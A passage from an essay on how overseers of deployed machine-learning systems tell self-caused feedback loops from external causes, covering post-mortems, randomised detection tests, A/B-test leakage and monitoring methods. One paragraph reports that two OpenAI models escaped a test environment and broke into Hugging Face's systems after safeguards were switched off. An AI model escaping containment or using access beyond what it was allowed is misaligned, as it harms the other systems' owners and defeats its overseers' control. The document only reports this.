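Companies have reasons to explain events in ways that suit them. In *Attributions in the Board Room* (1983), Bettman and Weitz found that companies writing to their shareholders blamed outside causes for bad results more often than they credited outside causes for good ones. Bad luck was a similarly convenient explanation for Goldman Sachs to give in August 2007. By that standard, the post-mortems are surprisingly frank. After a Microsoft 365 outage reached 74 countries in November 2026, Microsoft's first report
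attributed it to a defect in the company's own software (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

But accepting blame can also serve a company. Salancik and Meindl argued in *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control* (1984) that managers of companies with unstable results take responsibility for both good and bad outcomes to appear in control. A bug that engineers have found and fixed may worry customers less than a successful attack or a decline that nobody can explain.

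An internal explanation can also displace a more embarrassing one. In *Model output quality* (2025), a running log of that year's incident, Anthropic blamed bugs and denied that it ever intentionally lowers quality because of high demand. The detailed technical account supports the claim that bugs were the cause, but outsiders have less evidence for judging the denial.

An explanation can name a cause inside the AI system and still direct attention away from the people who run it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Unprecedented* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the social scientist Hannes Cools, who objected that describing this as an AI acting on its own deflects some of the criticism from the company, since people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Other experts thought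 the models' ingenuity was itself a real danger.

Cloudflare's account that its staff suspected an attack is more credible because it does not flatter the company. The suspicion was wrong, and Cloudflare said so within hours and published a screenshot of the chat. Its later actions are also consistent with its final explanation, as it has since built a system that releases configuration files gradually, monitors their effects and withdraws them automatically if something goes wrong. Google's engineers likewise acted on their explanation of Flu Trends' errors, although that explanation was probably wrong.

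Many reports give too little detail to show what operators first thought had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025) covers about four hours of trouble without naming a cause. *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), from the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, calls Microsoft's review of that outage "a pretty short write-up" for an incident of about five hours, and notes that the outage began with a repair meant to make the network more reliable.

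The selection of incidents also makes overseers look worse than they are. Suppose a team receives ten waves of complaints in a year, dismisses each as ordinary variation, and is right nine times. Those nine lead to no report. The tenth leads to a post-mortem in which the team explains that it mistook a real fault for noise. Someone who read only the team's post-mortems would conclude that it was wrong every time.

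## Randomised tests that reveal a system's own influence

Most incident reports describe engineers working backwards from a failure, but a team that suspects a feedback loop can look for one before anything fails. It can make small random changes to the system's behaviour, like the coin tosses on the imaginary video platform, and watch for their effects. Researchers at Google and at Utrecht University have developed three procedures based on this idea. Large platforms run a related test when they keep some users on an old version of a product. All of these tests can show that a system caused a change, but not whether its overseers had blamed something else.

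### Adding noise to predictions

A feedback loop can form without the overseers' knowledge. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) gives the example of a team that builds a classifier to estimate whether a search query has commercial intent, using the price advertisers pay per click as one input. The team that serves the ads hears about the classifier and starts fetching more candidate ads for queries with high scores. More ads then compete for those queries, the price per click rises, and the classifier scores the queries even higher. To the team that built the classifier, commercial interest in those queries would appear to be growing.

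Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed a way to detect such loops in 2014, without having to know where they run:

1. Compute each prediction as usual, add a small random number to it, and publish only the sum.
2. In the next period, record the new prediction for each item.
3. Regress the new predictions on the random numbers from the period before.

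The slope is the covariance of the new predictions with the noise, divided by the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise is +0.1 for half of the queries and −0.1 for the other half. If next week's scores average 0.06 higher in the first half, the slope is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, so each extra point in a published score raises the next score by 0.3 points.

The noise comes from a random number generator, so the news, seasons and advertisers' budgets that also affect next week's scores can correlate with it only by chance. The classifier doesn't use the noise in its own calculations, so the noise can affect the next prediction only if someone or something responds to the published score and changes the data that the classifier reads. Regressing next week's scores on this week's would not reveal such a feedback loop, because the two are nearly always strongly correlated even without one.

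The standard error of the slope is approximately:

√(natural variance / (n × noise variance))

Here n is the number of items, and the natural variance is how much the new predictions would vary without the added noise. With a natural variance of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 100,000 items, the error is √(1/1,000), or about 0.03. A slope of 0.3 would be unmistakable, but one of 0.03 could easily be chance. The team can reduce the error by first subtracting the part of next week's predictions that can be predicted from this week's. If this week's predictions account for three-quarters of the variance, the error halves.

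The paper's pilot study used a classifier from a working search engine, which Google was about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. The researchers took about 100,000 records from old logs and added artificial feedback to half of them, rather than looking for real feedback. Their rules raised some of the classifier's inputs after a high prediction. The method recovered the shape of this feedback fairly well, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction. An earlier version of the paper, *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013), also reports six simulations, including one with no feedback, and the method gave the right answer in all of them.

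Noise makes the published predictions worse. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* simulates a year of weekly predictions that the team corrects using its estimate of the feedback. With a noise level of 0.1, predictions were at first about as bad as with no correction, then improved quickly but unevenly. A level of 0.7 worked well. At 1.3, predictions started out poor, and the steadier later estimates did not make up for that.

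The method can't detect feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount, because such an effect doesn't depend on the published score. Many outside trends would also produce a uniform rise. The method also assumes that the model is fixed. If a model retrains on data that it has influenced, as in the example of the cooking forecasts, the noise on one item changes the new model only slightly, and that change then spreads over all the items. Comparing each item with its own noise would mostly miss this loop. If another team gets the original scores, the test will also miss any feedback through that team.

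### Predictions in a flipping pattern

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* proposes a more drastic test, CheckerBoard detection, which replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. In a lending example, the bank would group applicants into income bands and accept everyone in alternate bands. After a set number of applications, 1,000 by default, it would switch to accepting the other bands.

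For each period, the method measures how the mix of cases changed:

change = share of the last 100 cases − share of the first 100 cases

It calculates this separately for cases the pattern classified correctly and cases it got wrong. Suppose that in one period, the number of reliable borrowers the bank accepted rose from 15 of the first 100 applicants to 21 of the last 100, while the number of reliable borrowers it rejected fell from 15 to 14. The changes are +0.06 and −0.01. If the same difference appears period after period, accepting reliable borrowers is probably attracting more of them. An outside trend, such as a growing economy, should affect both groups and continue when the pattern flips.

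The researchers tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Each case came from one of many sources. A source's weight determined how often it produced cases, and a prediction about a source could raise or lower its weight. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the method reported a loop, for two versions of the simulation.

| Change in weight per prediction | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Predictions affect only one of two classes |
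|---|---|---|
| None (no loop) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The method found strong loops reliably, but it reported the weakest loops no more often than it reported loops that didn't exist. False detection rates ranged from 0 to 20 per cent across the experiments. The researchers call this promising, but they had set the significance threshold at 1 per cent, so the test is evidently less strict than intended. If 10 systems out of 100 have a loop and the method finds all 10, a false detection rate of 10 per cent means it would also flag 9 of the other 90. Nearly half of its alarms would then wrongly attribute behaviour to the system's own influence.

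When the researchers paired ADWIN, an ordinary drift alarm, with a simple model that created its own loop, it detected all but the weakest loops and outperformed CheckerBoard. But it would have raised the same alarm for an outside change, so it could not identify the cause. DDM, another drift alarm, responds to rising error rates. It detected none of the loops because they tended to make the model's predictions more accurate.

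Few companies would let a pattern make all their decisions, so the researchers also tried using the pattern for only some cases and a model for the rest. A model that guessed at random could decide up to three-quarters of the cases before detection suffered much. With a model that created a loop of its own, detection was already noticeably worse when the model decided a quarter. Such a model soon brings the data to a stable state, leaving no more change to detect, so the test suits a new system better than one that has been running for years. The researchers suggest starting with the pattern alone and gradually handing cases over to the model, which means the system would make its worst decisions at launch.

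The method also failed completely on credit card data where only 0.17 per cent of transactions were fraudulent. It performed poorly when sudden outside changes came more often than the pattern flipped. Even a slow outside change can cause a wrong result if it moves a cluster of cases from one band to the next within a single period. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real loop, since the researchers had to add artificial ones even to their real datasets.

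### Predictions by coin toss

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), two members of the same group, have since developed a simpler test in *Actions Have Consequences*, called OPAB (Outcome Performativity A/B Detection). It checks whether predicting a case's outcome changes that outcome. For instance, a lender that labels a borrower high-risk may charge more interest, and the higher payments may cause the predicted default.

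The overseer tosses a coin for each case to choose the prediction, acts on it, and waits for the outcome. A chi-squared test then compares how often the outcome occurred under each prediction. The test needs random predictions. If a bank instead compared borrowers its model had labelled high-risk with the rest, it would find more defaults among the high-risk borrowers even if the label had no effect, because the model had picked them for being likely to default.

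If the outcome occurs at rate p₀ under one prediction and p₁ under the other, the number of cases needed in each group is:

N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

The constant 3.841 is the value the chi-squared statistic must reach for significance at the 5 per cent level. For rates of 10 and 12 per cent, the top of the fraction is 0.44 − 0.0484 = 0.3916 and the bottom is 0.0008, so the formula gives about 1,880 cases per group.

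With N cases in each group, which Gower-Winter and Krempl describe as the minimum needed to detect an effect, the expected result lies right at the threshold of significance, so about half of such tests will miss the effect by chance. An overseer who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it needs roughly twice as many cases.

| Outcome rates | Cases per group for borderline significance | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
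|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 98 | about 200 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | about 3,800 |
| 10% and 10.5% | 28,300 | about 58,000 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. An overseer who can test only 1,000 cases per group and finds no effect has not ruled out a two-point effect.

They also applied the test to real data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. The site had placed some recommended items on the page at random, so they treated an item's position (left or right) as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was tiny, with a correlation of about 0.004. An effect of that size takes about 240,000 cases in total to reach borderline significance, and the test detected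 it in only 52 per cent of samples of 100,000.

This is the only one of the three methods that its inventors have tried on a real influence rather than a simulated one. But the case study doesn't show that men and women behave differently, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other can easily arise when the underlying effect is the same in both. The researchers also used the women's data to estimate a false detection rate of 5 per cent or less, which assumes that position has no effect in that group. They found that the test worked better on samples with equal numbers of clicks and non-clicks. Such samples reduce the data needed by less than they seem to, because a site has to show a great many items to collect the clicks.

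OPAB compares averages, so opposite effects can cancel out. If a high-risk label makes half of the borrowers more careful and pushes the other half into default, the overall default rate may not change. The method also detects only half of a feedback loop, the effect of predictions on outcomes. It doesn't detect whether a later model learns from the changed outcomes, which is what closes the loop. However, a team can run the test while it is still collecting training data, before it deploys any model.

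### Keeping some users on the old version

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who don't get a change that everyone else gets. If cooking videos become more popular among users who got the change but not in the holdout, the change probably caused the rise. If their popularity rises equally in both groups, the obvious conclusion is that the public has become more interested in cooking.

Holdouts matter most when effects are slow to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The platforms' experiments typically last between three days and three months, though at least seven platforms run some tests of single features for longer.

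Facebook ranked the feeds of a holdout group of users with fewer penalties for things like clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook had removed the penalties for everyone after a successful one-month test, activity would presumably have declined long afterwards, when few people would have thought of the ranking change. With no holdout left for comparison, Facebook could plausibly have blamed a rival app.

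The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests. Reversals mostly involved content quality, pricing, and games that charged players too aggressively. But public evidence is scarce, and the long experiments are unrepresentative. Teams tend to end tests early when the effects are large, and long holdouts require a lot of engineering work and keep improvements from some users.

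In many long holdouts, the comparison also shifts over time because the company keeps adding features for everyone outside the holdout. After two years, the difference between the groups reflects dozens of changes and can't be traced to any one of them. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the treatment can change even if engineers leave it alone, because the algorithms keep learning from new data.

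### When the control group changes too

Most experiments assign individual users at random but train one model on everybody's clicks. The treated users' behaviour then affects what the control users see. This can make an internal cause look external, even in a properly randomised experiment.

Suppose a platform promotes cooking videos, and promoting them to everyone would raise viewing by 10 minutes a week. Of this, 4 minutes come from the promotion itself. The other 6 come from the shared model, which learns from the extra clicks and recommends more cooking videos to all users. If the model's response is proportional to the share of users who get the promotion, experiments of different sizes would give these results:

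| Users who get the promotion | Rise among treated users | Rise among control users | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 4.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Half | 7 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |

Both experiments miss the part of the effect that comes from the feedback loop. In the larger one, viewing also rises by 3 minutes among users who got no promotion, which an overseer would naturally read as growing public interest in cooking. In the smaller one, viewing in the control group hardly changes, but the model has too little data from treated users to show what a full launch would do.

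Something like this seems to have happened on a large Google recommender. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed a test that promoted recently published content in some countries and not in others. Among the control countries, viewing of recent content rose more where users' tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries. The researchers call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They acknowledge that their comparison of countries before and during the test isn't rigorous proof. Countries with similar tastes might also follow the same fashions. But among treated countries, the overlap made almost no difference, which shared fashions would not so easily explain.

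In the sleep-reminder experiment, Luo and colleagues limited this problem by treating only a tenth of users. They note that any remaining leakage would make the control group more like the treated group, so the true effect was probably larger than they measured.

Sharing data can even make the worse algorithm win the test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares a greedy algorithm, which always recommends whatever has done best so far, with one that sometimes tries other options. On its own, the greedy algorithm can get stuck on a poor choice after some bad luck. In a shared experiment, the other algorithm loses some performance by trying options, and the greedy one benefits from the results and wins. When the company then gives the greedy algorithm to everyone, performance falls because nothing is exploring any more. The team may well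 look for an outside cause, since its own experiment favoured the greedy algorithm.

Li and colleagues suggest a warning sign that companies could check for as they gradually give a new algorithm more users. If the new algorithm looks better than the old one, but average performance across all users drops as its share grows, it may be relying on the old one's exploration. In their mathematical model, users' preferences never change. On a real platform, the stages happen at different times, so a public holiday could also cause the drop, and the team would again have to decide whether the system or an outside event was responsible.

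Giving each algorithm its own training data removes the leak, but both then learn from less data. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) illustrates this trade-off in a simulation where one algorithm uses information that the other doesn't have. The less informed algorithm kept drawing wrong conclusions from choices it couldn't explain when both trained on a common log, but not when each had a separate log.

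Other designs also have drawbacks. Assigning whole countries or clusters of similar users makes the results less precise and doesn't stop all leakage. A company can also switch the entire platform back and forth between two algorithms, but a user may see a product under one and buy it under the other.

### Tests that run through prices

Prices connect experimental groups in a similar way. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) studies automated auctions for advertising space at a company called Dable. For each opportunity, a model picks an ad and submits a bid, and the company gets a training record only if the bid wins. When two models are tested with a shared log, each learns partly from the other's records, which include ads it wouldn't have chosen and auctions it might have lost.

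Their solution is to share some of the records. The new model trains on a record from the old one only if the two would have acted similarly, by two measures:

ad disagreement = (new model's rank for the chosen ad) / (number of ads)

price disagreement = max(0, old bid − new bid) / old bid

Ranks start at 0, so if the new model would have ranked the chosen ad third out of 30, the ad disagreement is 2/30, or about 0.07. If the old model bid $1.00 and the new one would have bid $0.80, the price disagreement is 0.2. With a limit of 0.1 on each, the new model would not train on this record, because its lower bid might well have lost the auction. In a live test, models trained with such filters stayed closer to an uncontaminated reference model, on measures such as click rate, than models that shared all records or none. The best limits varied with the setting, so each company would have to find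 its own.

Oh and colleagues consider only how prices affect the training data. Trading algorithms are harder to test because everyone in a market trades at the same price. Suppose a firm randomly sends half of its orders through a new algorithm and half through the old one. If the new algorithm's buying pushes the price up, the old one pays more too, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the increase.

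The firm could still vary its trading at random over time. Suppose one of its ordinary orders moves the price by 1 basis point (a hundredth of a per cent), while everything else moves it by about 10 basis points in the next minute. If the firm tossed a coin before each order to decide whether to buy or sell, it could measure the effect from 1,600 orders with a standard error of a quarter of a basis point. The firm might be able to afford that with small orders, but nobody could make 1,600 sales like the one that preceded the flash crash.

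Results from small orders don't scale up in a simple way either. Under the square-root law, an order 100 times as large has only about ten times the effect, so multiplying the small order's effect by 100 would overestimate it about tenfold. Underestimating the effect is more dangerous. In the server simulation that Isaacs and colleagues ran, small random changes to normal traffic would have revealed no loop, because only a large surge set one off. Similarly, a market may absorb small test orders on a calm day but amplify a large sale on a volatile one.

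### When nobody should toss the coin

Random predictions are hardest to justify where a wrong one does serious harm. Suppose a hospital suspects that predicting a patient's death raises the death rate from 10 to 12 per cent, because staff switch to supportive care. To have an 80 per cent chance of confirming this with OPAB, the hospital would have to predict death for about 3,800 randomly chosen patients. No ethics committee should approve this test, because about 76 of those patients would die as a result if the suspicion were correct.

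A hospital might instead decide at random whether staff see the model's real prediction. Nobody would receive a false prediction, though some patients would miss out on any benefit the model brings. Withholding predictions is easier to defend before anyone knows whether the model helps than after doctors have come to rely on it.

Lenders have a similar problem, since deciding at random means refusing some reliable borrowers and lending to some people who may not be able to repay. Noise of the kind Wager and colleagues use would do less harm, because small changes to a credit score affect the decision only for applicants close to the cut-off, where the lender has little reason to prefer one answer to the other. But the lender then learns little about how a refusal affects applicants further from the cut-off. Loans also take years to go bad, so the lender may have replaced the model by the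 time it gets the result.

Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that when the effect is subtle and random assignment would be unethical or too expensive, it may be inappropriate to deploy a machine-learning model at all unless overseers can detect its influence without intervening. They add that such methods usually need even more data.

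## Diagnosis from records, and procedures that make overseers check themselves

Overseers who can't vary a system at random can still examine its records. A dashboard figure alone usually isn't enough to distinguish a feedback loop from an outside cause, but engineers often also know when the system retrained, when it failed to retrain, and what was happening elsewhere, which can sometimes settle the question.

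### Matching a swing to the system's own clock

AI systems retrain, refresh stored data and receive new software at recorded times. If a figure jumps whenever one of these events happens, the system may be the cause. This evidence is strongest when nothing outside the system is likely to follow the same schedule. For example, an attacker would have no reason to keep to Cloudflare's five-minute cycle. Human activity does follow daily and weekly cycles, so a weekly pattern in a system that retrains weekly is weak evidence that retraining caused it.

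The most useful records often come from times when the usual routine broke down. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) describes a distillation column in which sending more liquid back down the column makes the product purer. The plant's records show the opposite correlation, because the controller and the operators send more liquid back whenever purity is low. The paper suggests checking the logs for when automatic control was on, so that an analyst can treat the periods with and without it separately.

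The same approach can work for a recommender. Suppose a video platform retrains its model every Monday on the previous week's clicks. For months, users have clicked on 25 per cent of recommended cooking videos one week and 50 per cent the next. The logs show that the system recommends 12 cooking videos per user when the click rate is low and 4 when it is high.

A feedback loop could explain this. Users tire of cooking videos when they see 12 in a week, so they click on only a quarter of them. The next model learns that interest is low and recommends 4. Users click on half of those, and the model after that recommends 12 again.

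But many of the users also get paid every two weeks. Perhaps they eat out in the week after payday and click on a quarter of the cooking videos, however many they see, and cook at home in other weeks and click on half. The model is always a week behind, so it recommends 12 videos in the wrong weeks.

Both explanations fit every normal week. On the Monday of week 6, a storage fault stops the retraining, and the old model stays in place for another week.

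| Week | Retrained? | Loop: videos shown | Loop: click rate | Payday: videos shown | Payday: click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 4 | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| 5 | Yes | 12 | 25% | 12 | 25% |
| 6 | No | 12 | 25% | 12 | 50% |
| 7 | Yes | 4 | 50% | 12 | 25% |
| 8 | Yes | 12 | 25% | 4 | 50% |

In week 6 users see 12 videos for a second week. If the number of videos puts them off, the click rate stays at 25 per cent, but if payday is the cause, the click rate rises to 50 per cent. The predictions also differ in every later week, because the missed run delays the loop by a week but not payday.

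This comparison works only if the failure had nothing to do with users' interest in cooking. A storage fault is probably unrelated, but if the retraining job crashed because a holiday brought record traffic, the comparison would be unreliable, since the holiday could also have changed what people watched.

If the retraining has never failed, the overseer could look at a country where employers pay monthly. As long as the same model serves that country, users there also see 12 videos one week and 4 the next. If paydays cause the drops in click rate, the rate there should drop only once a month, in the week after payday, but if the loop causes them, it should drop every other week, as it does everywhere else.

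The overseer could also compare the click rate with something the system can't affect, such as restaurant bookings. If bookings don't rise after payday, the payday explanation looks weak. If they do, the outside rhythm is real, but it may still be too small to explain the swing. Searches on the platform would make a worse comparison, because recommendations can prompt searches. For Google Flu Trends, the CDC's figures from doctors were a good comparison. They showed that its estimates were too high, though not why.

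### What the shape of an oscillation can reveal

Engineers in chemical plants have worked on a similar problem for decades. *Diagnosis of Source of Oscillations in Linear Closed-Loop Chemical Processes* (2010) gives three main causes of oscillation in a control loop: a controller that corrects too aggressively, a sticking valve, and an outside disturbance.

The shape of the swing helps identify a sticking valve. The valve stays still while the controller's signal builds up, then jumps. According to ISA's *Closed loop control troubleshooting*, the controller's signal then looks like a triangular wave and the measured quantity looks more like a square one, whereas a badly tuned controller normally produces smooth waves in both. But an outside disturbance can be smooth too, so a smooth wave doesn't rule out an external cause.

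*Advances and New Directions in Plant-Wide Controller Performance Assessment* (Thornhill and Horch, 2006) reviews a case from a refinery where ten signals were oscillating. Analysis of the records sorted the signals into two groups, with periods of about seven minutes and a little over six. In the slower group, tests for distorted waves correctly identified the loop controlling the steam flow as the source. Water repeatedly collected beside a faulty steam sensor and siphoned away, and the controller was reacting to the false readings. The tests work because a plant smooths out a wave as it spreads, so the distortion is usually greatest near the source.

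The signals in the faster group, from two pressure controllers, had no such distortion. Thornhill and Horch suspected that the controllers were disturbing each other, because changing the target of one made both oscillate. They write that the question of whether a controller or something external generates an oscillation "has not yet been solved satisfactorily". *Diagnosis of root cause for oscillations in closed-loop chemical process systems* proposes a way to distinguish the two from recorded data, with simulated and industrial examples. But an overseer of a recommender has no valve to inspect, and would mostly face this harder question of whether the cause is a badly tuned loop or an outside disturbance.

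Plant engineers usually find the source of an oscillation by intervening in the control loop. Control Station's *Valve Stiction* recommends switching the controller to manual and holding its output constant. The source is inside the loop if the oscillation then stops, and outside if it continues. *Detection and Diagnosis of Oscillation in Control Loops* (1997) uses signs in the records mainly to choose which test of this kind to run. For a recommender, the equivalent experiment is to stop retraining for a few weeks, which requires no random predictions and may cause little disruption. If the oscillation shrinks without stopping, the loop was probably amplifying an outside rhythm.

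Power grids also oscillate. In *Data-Driven Diagnostics of Mechanism and Source of Sustained Oscillations*, Wang and Turitsyn (2015) looked for statistical signs of the cause. They used the signal's spectrum, which shows how much of its variation occurs at each frequency, and its excess kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and −1.5 for a pure sine wave. The table gives the range that covered 90 per cent of their 100 simulations of each mechanism.

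| Mechanism | Spectrum | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Random shocks keep disturbing a system that settles slowly | Broad peak | −0.68 to 0.56 |
| The system sustains a swing by itself | Broad peak | −1.29 to −0.88 |
| Something with a regular rhythm drives the swing | Thin spike | −1.45 to −1.43 |

Wang and Turitsyn call the last mechanism external, but their examples include control loops in power plants, which are outside the grid's basic dynamics but still part of the electricity industry. In the cooking example, weekly retraining and fortnightly pay would both produce thin spikes, because both follow a calendar. A thin spike is therefore a reason for an overseer to look for a regular schedule, which may well be the system's own.

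The method also needs a long record. Each simulation covered about 75 cycles. At one cycle every two weeks, that would take nearly three years, and the platform would probably replace its model many times in that period.

A system can swing regularly even when its feedback is set up well. *Feasibility of Pareto-Improving Damping Control of Forced Oscillations* (2026) notes that a persistent periodic disturbance can make even a well-damped grid oscillate. Engineers who responded by retuning their controllers would be mistaking an external cause for an internal one.

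### Cycles that customers did not cause

Supply-chain researchers use the term "rogue seasonality" for the cycles that Sterman's players produced. Shukla and Naim (2015), in *Rogue seasonality in supply chains*, define it as a cycle in a firm's orders and stocks that is absent from its customers' demand. They warn that firms could mistake it for a real seasonal pattern, and then raise and lower production to follow it or hold more stock. They cite an estimate that it raises a single firm's costs by 10 to 20 per cent. They don't say how often managers mistake it for real seasonality.

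The test compares the spectrum of each of the firm's series, such as orders, stock and shipments, with that of customer demand. If the firm's series resemble each other but not demand, the firm is probably causing the cycle itself. *Rogue seasonality detection in supply chains* (Shukla, Naim and Thornhill, 2012) had proposed this approach, and the later paper checked it on a simulated beer game with different delays, batch sizes and demand patterns. A numerical index of how strongly the series differed from demand reliably measured the problem. A yes-or-no verdict was harder because some of the firm's series could still resemble demand, and the researchers would have to decide how many to allow.

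The idea also has some support outside simulations. According to Shukla and Naim, the earlier paper *An exploratory study to identify rogue seasonality using spectral principal component analysis* used monthly records from a steel supply network to tell cycles the network generated itself from cycles with outside causes.

The test requires a record of demand that the firm didn't influence. A shop's sales nearly meet this requirement, but a recommender's clicks don't, because the system chose what users could click on. An overseer would again need a record like restaurant bookings.

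### Tools built for machine learning

Several research tools are designed to trace a change in an AI system's data to its source. Most were built to find software faults, so overseers need to know how they handle feedback loops.

Leest and colleagues, in their proposal for causal system maps, describe a company that uses one model to predict which customers will leave and another to choose promotions for them. When the rankings of promotions shift, the map leads the investigators through three questions:

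1. Which part of the system, and therefore which team, does the shift come from?
2. Which component in that part could have caused it?
3. If no component did, can a known outside change explain it?

At each step, an algorithm estimates how much of the shift disappears when one component returns to its earlier behaviour. The investigators consider external causes only after ruling out internal faults, and they may conclude "cannot determine". Both features should make them less likely to blame external causes by mistake.

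The map can include an arrow from the company's decisions to its customers, so someone could draw a feedback loop on it. But the algorithm looks for a component whose behaviour has changed. In the cooking example, the model and the users follow the same rules every week, and the swing comes from how those rules combine. The investigators would probably find no fault and move on to outside explanations such as payday.

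*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that separates changes in the population from faults in the software that records it. On a music service, for example, recorded listening may fall because people are losing interest or because a fault has filled some users' records with zeros. The method takes old data with known outcomes, recreates the suspected faults in it, and reweights the users to match the current mix. Running the model on this adjusted data gives an estimate of its current performance.

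For music-service data with missing values, the combined method's estimates of the model's F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, were wrong by 6.8 points on average. Treating the whole shift as a change in the population gave an average error of 9.9 points, treating it all as a recording problem gave 15.7, and assuming that performance had not changed gave 11.2. On loan data with the same kind of fault, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1 than the combined method did.

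The researchers had introduced the faults themselves and gave the method their details, so this mainly tested its ability to estimate the damage rather than find the cause. In a separate twelve-week demonstration, the method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

This method also doesn't account for a model's own influence. If bad recommendations drove listeners away, the method would count their departure as a change in the population. An overseer can use it to find out how much damage a fault is doing, but shouldn't take "population change" to mean "external cause". The researchers also caution that their results may not extend to models that retrain continually, which are the most likely to form a feedback loop.

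### Monitoring a model that changes its own results

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) deals with a model's influence on the outcomes it predicts. Its example is a hospital model that predicts readmissions within 30 days. Follow-up appointments for the patients the model flags can prevent some readmissions, which makes the model seem to overstate their risk.

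The hospital might try to avoid this by checking the model only on flagged patients who had no follow-up. That doesn't work either, because doctors tend to leave out the healthier ones. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients:

| | Frail patients | Sturdy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Readmission rate without follow-up | 60% | 20% |
| Share whom doctors follow up | 90% | 50% |
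| Number without follow-up | 50 | 250 |
| Number of those readmitted | 30 | 50 |

Without any follow-up, 40 per cent of the flagged patients would return. Of the 300 who had none, only 80 return, or 27 per cent. The hospital can correct this by weighting each of these 300 patients by one divided by their chance of getting no follow-up. Each frail patient then counts ten times and each sturdy patient twice, so the 30 frail and 50 sturdy patients who return give a rate of (30 × 10 + 50 × 2)/1,000, or 40 per cent.

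The correction works poorly when doctors nearly always follow the model's suggestions. If they followed up 99 per cent of frail patients, each of the five who were not followed up would count a hundred times, and one chance recovery would noticeably change the result. This problem becomes more likely as the model becomes more accurate.

Feng and colleagues compared six monitoring methods that allow for the model's influence with a naive one that doesn't, in twelve simulated situations where patients' risks suddenly rose. The naive method gave the fastest alarm when the risk rose for everyone, but only because the model's measured accuracy had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In other situations, the naive method was among the slowest.

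The most sensitive method checked whether the model's predictions were too confident for any group of patients. It worked about as well on ordinary records as on data from randomly assigned follow-ups, which is encouraging for hospitals that can't randomise. But when used on ordinary records, the method assumes that the hospital recorded everything that influenced both doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes, and nobody can confirm that from the records.

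These methods can keep an overseer from mistaking the effect of follow-up appointments for a change in the patients. They don't identify the cause of a real decline in accuracy. Feng and colleagues leave that to a quality team, which has to investigate each alarm.

### Procedures for the people who investigate

A team could require its engineers to write down an internal explanation, and the evidence against it, before accepting an external one. On the video platform, an engineer who attributed the swing to payday would first have to describe how retraining could produce the same swing, then check what happened in week 6. OpenAI's staff did something similar when they asked what they would see if goblins had become fashionable across the internet, and found that the data didn't match.

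Such a rule should specifically require overseers to consider how the system's earlier outputs could have produced the data, because a search for faults can miss a loop in which nothing is broken.

Causal system maps incorporate the same order of investigation, but Leest and colleagues say controlled experiments and trials in working companies still need to be done. Their proposal is a good argument for the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule changes what people conclude. The same doubt applies to the debriefings after beer games.

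Overseers can also record their first explanations and score them later. When an alert arrives, the engineer writes down the probability that the cause is external. If these probabilities average 70 per cent over 20 incidents, but later investigation finds an external cause in only 8 (40 per cent), the team has been too quick to blame external causes. If the figures were reversed, it would have been too quick to blame the system.

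Scoring an explanation requires knowing the actual cause, and teams investigate some incidents less thoroughly than others. A team may never re-examine an incident it closed as "seasonal", and would then miss any error in that diagnosis. It should therefore pick some incidents at random to investigate fully, including ones that everyone thinks they understand. The logs that Paich and Sterman's students kept show that recording explanations is practical, but nobody scored those explanations, so we don't know whether scoring would help.

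Independent review would help most when the people who built a system are reluctant to blame it. A reviewer from another team has less to defend but also knows less about the system, and may not have heard, for example, that retraining failed in week 6. A second opinion also cannot make up for missing data, because two people looking at the same ambiguous dashboard could agree on the wrong answer.

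### The cost of suspecting the system too much

All of these procedures could make overseers blame the system too often. Imagine 100 unexplained changes, of which 20 are internal and 80 external. The figures for how well the overseers do are invented:

| | Internal causes missed | External causes blamed on the system | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new rule | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 16 |
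| After the new rule | 4 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 24 |

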